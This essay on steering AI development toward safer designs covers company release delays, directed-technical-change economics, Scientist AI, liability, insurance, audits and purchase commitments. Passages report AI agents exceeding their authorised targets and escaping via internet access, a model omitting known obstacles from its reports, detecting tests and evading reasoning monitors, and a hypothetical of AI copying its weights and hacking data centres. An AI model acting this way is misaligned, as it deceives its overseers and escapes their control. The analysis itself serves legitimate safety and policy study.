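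By the end of November, mainly the timing of releases had changed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). That was two to seven weeks after customers would have received GPT-6.1 Astra. InfoCity describes the new model as suited to scientific research, engineering and professional documents, and OpenAI had sold GPT-6 Astra for much the same uses. Anthropic released new versions of Claude in September and November, so its delay affected only a later model.

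Investors showed no sign of objecting to the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day Amodei published his essay, according to Tech Trenches, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought.

Some of the changes affect the direction of development. OpenAI's agents now practise on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. This may not change their abilities much, because OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and plans to restore it when better safeguards "justify broader internet access", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

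At Anthropic, the change may go further. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post reads Amodei's essay to mean that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If they stay there, the company will learn more about safety and less about capabilities, which is a change of direction even if it still releases every product. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, though it can use the model for safety research during that time. But Anthropic decides which research counts as safety, and the history of RLHF shows how hard it can be to separate safety research from capabilities research.

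The models' behaviour also improved, but not with every release. After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more likely than earlier models to exceed its instructions.

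According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind on alignment, because the problem gets harder and the tests less reliable as models improve.

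Overall, the companies built the same kind of autonomous agent for the same customers, with more testing and stronger containment. That could still change. Exame reports that staff at both companies told Axios that some unreleased models might never reach the public, and that colleagues were discussing whether to stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced a general halt. Withholding a model from the public would change what customers can buy more than what the company builds, and Anthropic said that withholding one wouldn't remove the risk.

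### The cost of waiting for alarms

The harm that incidents do counts against a strategy that relies on them. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. According to the essay, a worse incident would be welcome, such as AI copying its own weights out of a company and hacking data centres before people contain it. But nobody can choose how far such an incident goes, and by the essay's own account, people may not know whether AI systems can already take over. The essay's advice to delay controls until the second phase is dangerous if companies recognise that phase too late.

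Companies may also react to an incident without fixing its cause. Cutting off internet access blocks the route by which OpenAI's models escaped, but it doesn't remove whatever made them exceed their instructions. A company that wants fewer embarrassing incidents could even train its models in ways that hide misbehaviour. This is why, according to the essay, it is still valuable for people who care about extreme risks to do safety work inside AI companies, even if the companies would otherwise have hired someone else.

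Alarm can fade quickly, as the thermostat analogy implies. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than two weeks. The company kept its stricter rules after training resumed and says they slow its releases, but it can relax them whenever it judges that the danger has passed. Jackson praises OpenAI for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra but worries that a private company made the decision.

Earlier research also affects how well companies respond to an alarm. OpenAI could expand its monitoring within weeks because it already had methods for reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to document the safety of a training run before continuing it, ideally with a structured argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Without such methods, OpenAI might have responded to the same alarm with only a longer pause or a hurried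 repair.

The essay makes a similar argument about policy, suggesting that countries might have prepared better for Covid-19 if well-funded groups had had plans ready before the pandemic. The same reasoning supports doing technical research before an AI disaster, including some research that might make a disaster less likely. A worried company may decide to do 150 units of safety work instead of 100, but what that work achieves depends on the methods available.

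### Work that companies wouldn't replace

By the essay's argument, outside research is most likely to add something when no company would soon fund it and it wouldn't prevent today's visible failures. Ambitious attempts to align far more capable systems fit this description because they may have no use in current products. The essay suggests that funders ask whether an AI company might produce the same work within a couple of months. This is easier to judge for a new test of today's agents than for a theory that may take ten years. However, a theory nobody needs for ten years is also unlikely to lead a company to spend less on safety now.

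Research on how countries could verify an AI treaty also passes both tests. A company has little to gain from developing ways to check whether its own government is keeping a promise to limit AI. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Because the United States isn't that far ahead of China, he thinks this would probably require international coordination. If he is right, delays of a few weeks can't replace an agreement that both countries can verify.

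The essay also recommends funding advocacy for laws against extreme AI risks. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* ("p(doom)" means the probability of an AI catastrophe) likewise recommends spending more on lobbying and policy, preferably without cutting research budgets.

Advocacy can also provoke a reaction, because AI companies may spend more on lobbying against it. The essay argues that this at least costs them money, whereas free safety research saves them money. It also predicts that each extra dollar of lobbying will achieve less, and argues that public distrust of technology companies gives their critics an advantage. These are guesses about politics, and Trump still opposed slowing AI down after the incidents of 2026.

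Independent checks are useful sooner, and companies can't easily replace them with their own safety work. However often OpenAI tests its own repairs, outsiders have to take its word for the results. They also have to take Anthropic's word about its training schedule, which they haven't seen. An outside group with access to the repairs and the schedule could tell investors and governments whether the companies did what they announced.

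## Can the direction be changed on purpose, and what has to accompany the research?

Independent checks can show whether a company kept its promises, but they don't give customers a safer kind of AI to buy. Supporters of *differential technological development* want to provide one by deliberately speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. For example, they might fund defences against cyberattacks before AI makes attacks easier. This strategy can work only if people have some choice over which technologies come first, which some developers of AI agents deny.

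### The argument that the future is already fixed

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that AI will inevitably replace human labour, because an agent that does a whole job is worth far more than a tool that helps someone do it. The three founded Mechanize, which sells training tasks to AI companies and aims to automate the whole economy. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there, so the founders benefit if readers conclude that holding back would be pointless.

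Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way to produce aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. They conclude that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist, whoever makes them. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

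Barnett and colleagues also argue that bans fail when a technology gives its users a large advantage. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years. Governments held back nuclear power, but people could still get electricity from coal, gas and dams. Nuclear weapons had no comparable substitute, and many countries built them. They regard human cloning as a special case because it would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage.

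Barnett and colleagues think AI agents would quickly give an advantage. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without any people. They accept that tools are useful while AI is still limited, but they expect agents to win in the long run and think any country that refused to use agents would fall far behind.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that removing one inventor rarely prevents an invention, but much weaker evidence that nobody can choose between two possible inventions. The examples also include only things that people did invent, because a possible invention that nobody made leaves no rival patents for a historian to find.

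### Unused inventions and subsidised ones

*Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the essay, gives examples of technologies that people knew about and didn't use. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. The Incas used llamas to carry goods but not to pull anything. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that serves individual users, so he has a commercial interest in the debate.

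Some historians say the carts were missing because there were no suitable animals to pull them. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. But carts may not have been worth building on steep or rough ground. If so, their absence fits the claim that incentives decide what people use.

Renewable energy supports Drago's argument better because the incentives changed. Solar power was once much more expensive than fossil fuels. Governments subsidised it anyway, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they sold more of them, and solar power can now compete on price. Drago adds that AI developed partly in the same way. OpenAI began as a non-profit, with $1 billion promised by donors who expected no return.

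Barnett and colleagues could answer that solar power replaced something that did the same job, which their theory allows. Drago objects that their theory can't be disproved if they decide only afterwards which technologies had substitutes. His objection is fair, so settling the dispute would require measuring, before any policy took effect, how well a safer kind of AI could do the work that customers want from agents.

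Drago expects automation to create a market for alternatives to it, which he calls a *countermarket*. He thinks workers who fear losing their jobs will pay for tools that keep them competitive, much as people who gained weight on fast food now buy drugs to lose it. He points out that workers outnumber employers, and thinks companies that sell to individuals can improve their products faster. But he concedes that this market would become much less attractive if many workers lost their incomes first, so he wants funders to support such tools now.

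A countermarket can form only if the people at risk can buy something that protects them. A translator can pay for software that makes her faster, but not for protection from every agent that other companies use, just as nobody can buy a cooler climate for themselves. This is partly why solar power needed subsidies.

Tools that protect workers may also do little to make AI safer in other ways. Drago's own company is working on AI agents that learn a person's knowledge and values and then complete tasks on that person's behalf. He also recommends powerful systems for narrow scientific problems, modelled on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. These are closer to what many safety researchers consider a safer design, because they make predictions and leave people to decide what to do.

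Even if the direction of technology is fixed, people may still be able to choose how the change happens. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts that technology largely shapes society but argues that the way a change happens matters too. Canada and India both became independent of Britain, for instance, but Canada did so gradually and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Keller worries that faster automation would leave less time to prepare, but also that delay would lead to deaths that self-driving cars could prevent. This argument is about the speed of change, so it applies even if Barnett and colleagues are right about its direction.

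### Can governments tell which technology to favour?

A government that wants to steer AI has to know where to steer it. In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* (2025), the economist Nathan Goldschlag doubts that officials can know this. Even the inventor of the laser was still looking for uses for it several years after inventing it, and called it "a solution seeking a problem". Lasers now read bar codes, carry telephone calls and cut tissue in surgery.

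Goldschlag mainly criticizes the proposal to discourage "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without raising productivity enough to create jobs elsewhere. Self-checkout machines are the usual example. To identify such a technology in advance, officials would have to predict whether it will replace workers or help them, how much more firms will produce, and whether other industries will hire the people who lose their jobs. They would also have to guess which later inventions might depend on it.

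Automatic telephone switching shows how difficult this would have been. It put many American women who worked as operators out of their jobs, and those who found new work often earned less. But younger women found jobs in other industries, and the technology led to the digital switches that modern communication depends on. Goldschlag would rather governments help displaced workers than stop such inventions. He also fears that the largest AI companies, which know far more about the technology than regulators do, would shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors.

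Others want governments to try to change the direction. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz set out what makes an invention good for workers, including whether it makes their labour more useful and how well paid the affected workers are. A summary of the paper recommends steering technology in the short term while building new institutions for the long term. IPPR's *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026) argues that governments should deliberately direct AI toward public value and have so far been too timid.

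Goldschlag's objection is most convincing when a policy depends on a forecast about jobs. A carbon tax doesn't require officials to forecast which technology will succeed. They only have to measure emissions, and inventors can look for the cheapest way to reduce them. AI risk has no unit as convenient as a tonne of carbon dioxide, so a similar policy for AI would require safety researchers to find something officials could measure.

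### When a temporary subsidy is enough

In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues work out when a government can redirect research and then stop paying for it. In their model, an economy produces goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. Researchers choose which technology to improve, and each success builds on earlier progress in the same technology. Dirty technology starts out more advanced.

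The price and market size effects both apply here, and researchers also earn more from working on a technology that is already more advanced. When clean and dirty inputs are good substitutes, market size and earlier progress outweigh price, so all researchers work on the dirty technology and its lead keeps growing.

If both kinds of research are equally difficult, and we ignore progress made in the current period, the return on clean research relative to dirty research is

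(A_c/A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1)).

Here A_c and A_d are the levels of clean and dirty technology, ε is how easily one input can replace the other, and α is the share of income spent on machines. Acemoglu and colleagues set α to one third and try ε = 3 and ε = 10. The table shows the results.

| Level of clean technology compared with dirty | Relative return on clean research, ε = 3 | Relative return on clean research, ε = 10 |
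|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 2% |
| 80% | 74% | 26% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 125% | 135% | 381% |

When clean and dirty technologies are close substitutes, a change of direction is therefore harder to start but easier to sustain. If clean technology is 20% behind and ε is 3, a subsidy of about 35% makes clean research as profitable as dirty research. If ε is 10, the subsidy has to be about 280%, because customers have little use for a product that does the same job slightly worse. Once clean technology is ahead, customers prefer it for the same reason, and the government can end the subsidy.

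The time this takes depends on the size of the gap. If subsidised clean technology improves by 2% a year while dirty technology stands still, it closes a 20% gap in about 11 years. If the government waits ten years, during which dirty technology improves by 2% a year, catching up then takes about 21 years. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay would reduce welfare by as much as a permanent fall in consumption of 0.04% to 8.5%, depending on ε and on how much weight people give to the future.

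A temporary subsidy is enough only if ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 in this example, and the environment isn't already close to disaster. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, the economy keeps using more of the dirty input as it grows, even when all research is clean, so the government has to intervene permanently. If ε is below 1, people need both inputs together, and only an end to economic growth prevents disaster.

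Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best policy combines a subsidy for clean research with a tax on pollution. The tax reduces pollution now, while the subsidy changes what researchers work on. A tax alone could do both, but a tax high enough to make researchers switch would cut production more than the pollution justifies. In one of their simulations, the tax would have to start 40 times higher without the subsidy.

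This model is also relevant to the claim that if one country doesn't build a technology, another will. In a version with two regions, Acemoglu and colleagues find that regulation in the richer region alone may prevent a global disaster if clean technology is a close enough substitute for dirty technology. This presumably works because other countries want the clean technology once it is better. A ban in one country doesn't give other countries that reason to follow.

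The model assumes that progress in dirty technology does nothing for clean technology. AI is different, because a company can build both an agent and a simple drafting tool on the same language model. A safer design could therefore catch up sooner by building on progress that investors funded for agents. But staying ahead would also be harder, because companies could use much of the research behind the safer design to improve their agents.

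### What car makers did when fuel became more expensive

The car industry shows how companies respond when the cost of a harmful technology rises. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied patents from 3,412 firms and individual inventors between 1986 and 2005. They classed patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for petrol and diesel engines as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan.

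Car makers face roughly the same world oil price, but fuel taxes differ between countries, and each company depends on some countries more than others. Aghion and colleagues estimated this dependence from where each company had patented its inventions before 1986. If a company had filed 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American fuel prices got twice the weight of German ones, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. Because the weights came from earlier years, a company's later inventions couldn't affect them.

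In a study of the car industry by Aghion and colleagues, companies filed about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones when fuel prices rose by 10%. The estimate for clean patents is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from about 2% to 17%. When the researchers used fuel taxes instead of prices, a 10% higher tax went with 4% more clean patents and 2% fewer dirty ones. They found no clear effect on clean patents with one alternative statistical method, but had reasons to think it suited their data poorly. In a review of this research, *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), who both worked on the car study, report ample evidence that innovation responds to energy prices.

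Companies tended to continue in the direction they had already taken. A company with a 10% larger stock of dirty patents went on to file about 5.4 to 5.6% more dirty patents but only 1.4% more clean ones. A company was also more likely to develop clean technology if its inventors worked in countries where other firms had developed more of it.

Government research subsidies had no detectable effect on clean patents. They were associated with slightly more patents for fuel-efficient petrol and diesel engines, which Aghion and colleagues call "grey". Most of the subsidies were for energy efficiency, so the money seems to have gone mainly to improving the existing technology rather than replacing it. This is consistent with the case for subsidising clean research, but it shows that a subsidy has to be aimed at the alternative technology itself.

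Much of AI safety research resembles grey inventions, which make a polluting technology more efficient. A more efficient engine burns less fuel per kilometre, but it also makes driving cheaper and petrol cars more attractive, so total emissions may rise or fall. Better monitoring of agents likewise reduces the risk from each agent but makes agents easier to sell. Funding for "AI safety" could therefore produce safer agents without making any alternative to agents more competitive.

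### What vaccine makers did when governments increased demand

Governments can also make a technology more profitable by increasing demand for it. Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) studies American policies meant to increase the use of existing vaccines. Healthcare Economist's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Vaccine Policy on R&D* mentions two of them. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended vaccinating all infants against hepatitis B, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began covering flu vaccination.

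These policies led companies to expect more buyers for a new vaccine against the same disease, but didn't pay anyone to do research. Finkelstein found that the policies were associated with 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines. Some trials fail, so the number of new vaccines probably rose by less.

Finkelstein judged the additional research socially wasteful for several diseases, although the amounts were small. For example, a company can profit from a new vaccine by taking customers from one that already works, without preventing much more disease. But in one case, the new research had greater benefits than vaccinating more people with the existing vaccine.

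The vaccine and car studies contradict the claim that nobody can influence what gets invented, but they don't refute everything Barnett and colleagues argue. Electric cars compete with petrol cars, and a new vaccine competes with an older one or fills an obvious gap. Neither case involved a government persuading companies to give up something customers had no substitute for.

### What a safer kind of AI would need

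Either a price on harm or a better substitute can lead a company to choose the safer product, as the example of the agent and the drafting tool showed. But even with a price on harm, a company will choose the riskier product if that product is worth enough more to cover the harm it does.

Someone also has to buy the safer product before it is cheap. Early buyers of solar panels paid for the experience that later made panels affordable. Drago gives the similar example of the American Moon programme, which provided a stable early market for integrated circuits, the predecessors of today's chips. Without such buyers, we may never find out how cheap a safer kind of AI could become.

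Whether AI agents have a close substitute depends on the task. A company can use a good prediction of whether a chemical is toxic without giving any AI system control over a laboratory. But if it needs to answer 10,000 customers overnight, a system that drafts answers for staff to approve is much less useful than an agent that sends them. Businesses already spend heavily on agents that complete programming tasks, so a design that only gives advice would probably start far behind in the largest AI market.

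### Scientist AI

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design for such a substitute, called Scientist AI. One part of the system would produce theories that could explain observations, and another would use these theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals in the world and take no actions.

Scientist AI is supposed to report its uncertainty. For instance, three equally plausible theories might put the chance that a drug damages the liver at 0%, 10% and 80%. A system that used only the first theory would call the drug safe. Scientist AI would average the three and report a 30% chance, and it could also show that the theories disagree.

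The 2025 proposal described a design and a research plan, not a trained system that customers could compare with a commercial agent. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors. Anthropic's initial public offering raised about 2,700 times as much. Donors can pay for early work without expecting sales, as governments did with solar power. But $30 million would cover only a small part of the cost of training a leading model, so LawZero would probably have to build on models that other organisations trained.

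Research laboratories are natural customers for the system. A drug company could use it to decide which compounds to test, and scientists already value AlphaFold, which only makes predictions. But a laboratory might still prefer an agent that also plans and runs experiments, especially if reliable predictions made that agent better.

Companies that use agents might buy Scientist AI sooner, as a guardrail. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the probability was too high. But this would make Scientist AI a complement to agents rather than a substitute for them, so like other safety products, it could reduce or increase total risk.

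False alarms would largely determine whether a guardrail sold. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. If the guardrail catches nine of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, employees have to review about 109 actions a day, which takes about nine hours at five minutes each. If it wrongly blocks only 0.1%, they review about 19 actions in about an hour and a half. Researchers who want companies to adopt a guardrail therefore need to measure how often it blocks ordinary work as well as how often it catches harmful actions.

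Customers could also turn a system that only answers questions into an agent, using a program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and carries out that action. The easier this is, the better Scientist AI would compete with agents, but the more of its safety advantage it would lose. A developer could refuse to sell it for this purpose, but customers who wanted an agent would then buy one from someone else.

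### Liability and insurance

Liability law can make companies pay for the harm they cause. To apply it, courts need reliable records of what an AI system did and ways to tell whether the harm came from the model, the company that adapted it or the person who gave it instructions. Safety researchers could provide both by developing tamper-resistant logs and tests that rerun an incident with one component changed.

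They could also help by building a working alternative. In many American states, someone who claims that a product is defectively designed must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. At present, an agent's developer could argue that nothing safer would have done the job. That defence would be much weaker if Scientist AI or another safer system could do it at a similar cost. A close substitute would make liability more effective and give customers another product to buy.

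Vaccine history suggests that liability can change investment but can also discourage valuable products. In 1986 the United States set up a compensation fund that protected the makers of some childhood vaccines from most lawsuits. This was the third of the policies Finkelstein studied, so the increase in trials came partly from reducing liability. Lawmakers who increase liability for AI might discourage useful medical systems along with dangerous agents, unless courts can tell the two apart.

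No one seems to have made a comparable measurement of how liability affects AI investment. Researchers could adapt the method Aghion and colleagues used with fuel taxes and compare AI companies that depend to different degrees on countries or states that change their liability laws. But unlike a fuel tax, which drivers pay on every litre, damages are due only after an accident, and a developer can't pay more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a company too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it.

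Insurance turns the chance of a future lawsuit into a bill that a company pays now. To set the price, an insurer needs to know how often a system fails, how much each failure costs, and how likely many customers are to suffer the same failure at once. The last is unusually important for AI because thousands of businesses may use the same model.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 10 losses a year, costing $10 million, and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If a single fault in a shared model causes all the losses at once, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. An insurer that can't tell these cases apart may refuse to sell cover. Ordinary safety tests measure how often a single system fails, so insurers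 also need research on which failures different systems share.

Some insurers have begun excluding AI from their policies, and others have begun selling cover for AI agents. These changes affect who bears a loss and perhaps how many businesses use AI. There is no evidence yet that they have led investors to move money from riskier designs to safer ones. That shift would require insurers to charge noticeably different prices for the two.

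### Required audits

A law can also require developers to let outsiders examine their systems, as Illinois's SB 315 would. An audit produces information that insurers, courts, customers and investors can act on, but it doesn't make anyone pay for harm or buy a safer product. If they ignore the information, the developer has to pay for the audit but has little reason to change what it builds.

For audits to be useful, researchers have to develop tests that predict how a system will behave in use. Such tests have become harder to develop as models get better at detecting them. An auditor also needs an agreed standard for what counts as a failure, and access to the version the company actually uses.

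Audits have changed how companies protect their systems. After METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, OpenAI worked on fixing them. But it kept developing the same kind of agent, and nobody has shown that the findings changed what investors were willing to fund.

In the car study, Aghion and colleagues included a score from 0 to 5 for how strictly countries limited exhaust pollutants, and found no significant effect on either clean or dirty patents. A car maker could often meet such limits by improving a petrol engine, so the limits gave it little reason to develop an electric one. An AI company could similarly pass an audit by adding safeguards to an agent. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizable effect. One more point of strictness could have been associated with anything from about a quarter fewer clean patents to a third more.

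### Purchase commitments

The most direct way to create demand for a safer product is to promise to buy it before it exists. Suppose a start-up would need $200 million to develop a non-agentic system for checking medical research, with a 30% chance of success. If it expects success to bring $250 million in profit from ordinary customers, the project is worth 0.3 × $250 million = $75 million, far less than it costs. To justify the investment, the start-up would need a profit of at least $667 million if it succeeds. A government or a group of hospitals would therefore have to promise purchases that add about $417 million in profit.

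Unlike a research grant, a commitment would cost the buyers nothing if the project failed. This makes it attractive when officials know what they want but not who can build it. It also avoids part of Goldschlag's objection, because officials don't have to predict which method will work. But a start-up with no money would still need investors or a grant to fund the research up front.

Vaccine policy provides the best evidence that expected purchases can change what companies develop. The nearest evidence from AI is the growth in software products at Chinese firms that won government contracts for facial recognition. There seems to be no study of a commitment to buy safer AI, so its effect on investment is unknown.

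The Chinese police could easily check whether a system recognised faces. Safety is harder to specify, and a company that can earn hundreds of millions of dollars by meeting a specification has a strong incentive to look for gaps in it. For example, if a buyer required only that a system take few harmful actions in a test, a company could deliver an ordinary agent that behaved well whenever it detected that it was being tested. Researchers would have to provide tests of whether the system's probabilities are accurate on questions it hasn't seen, whether it stays within its limits when nobody seems to be watching, and how easily a customer could turn it into an agent.
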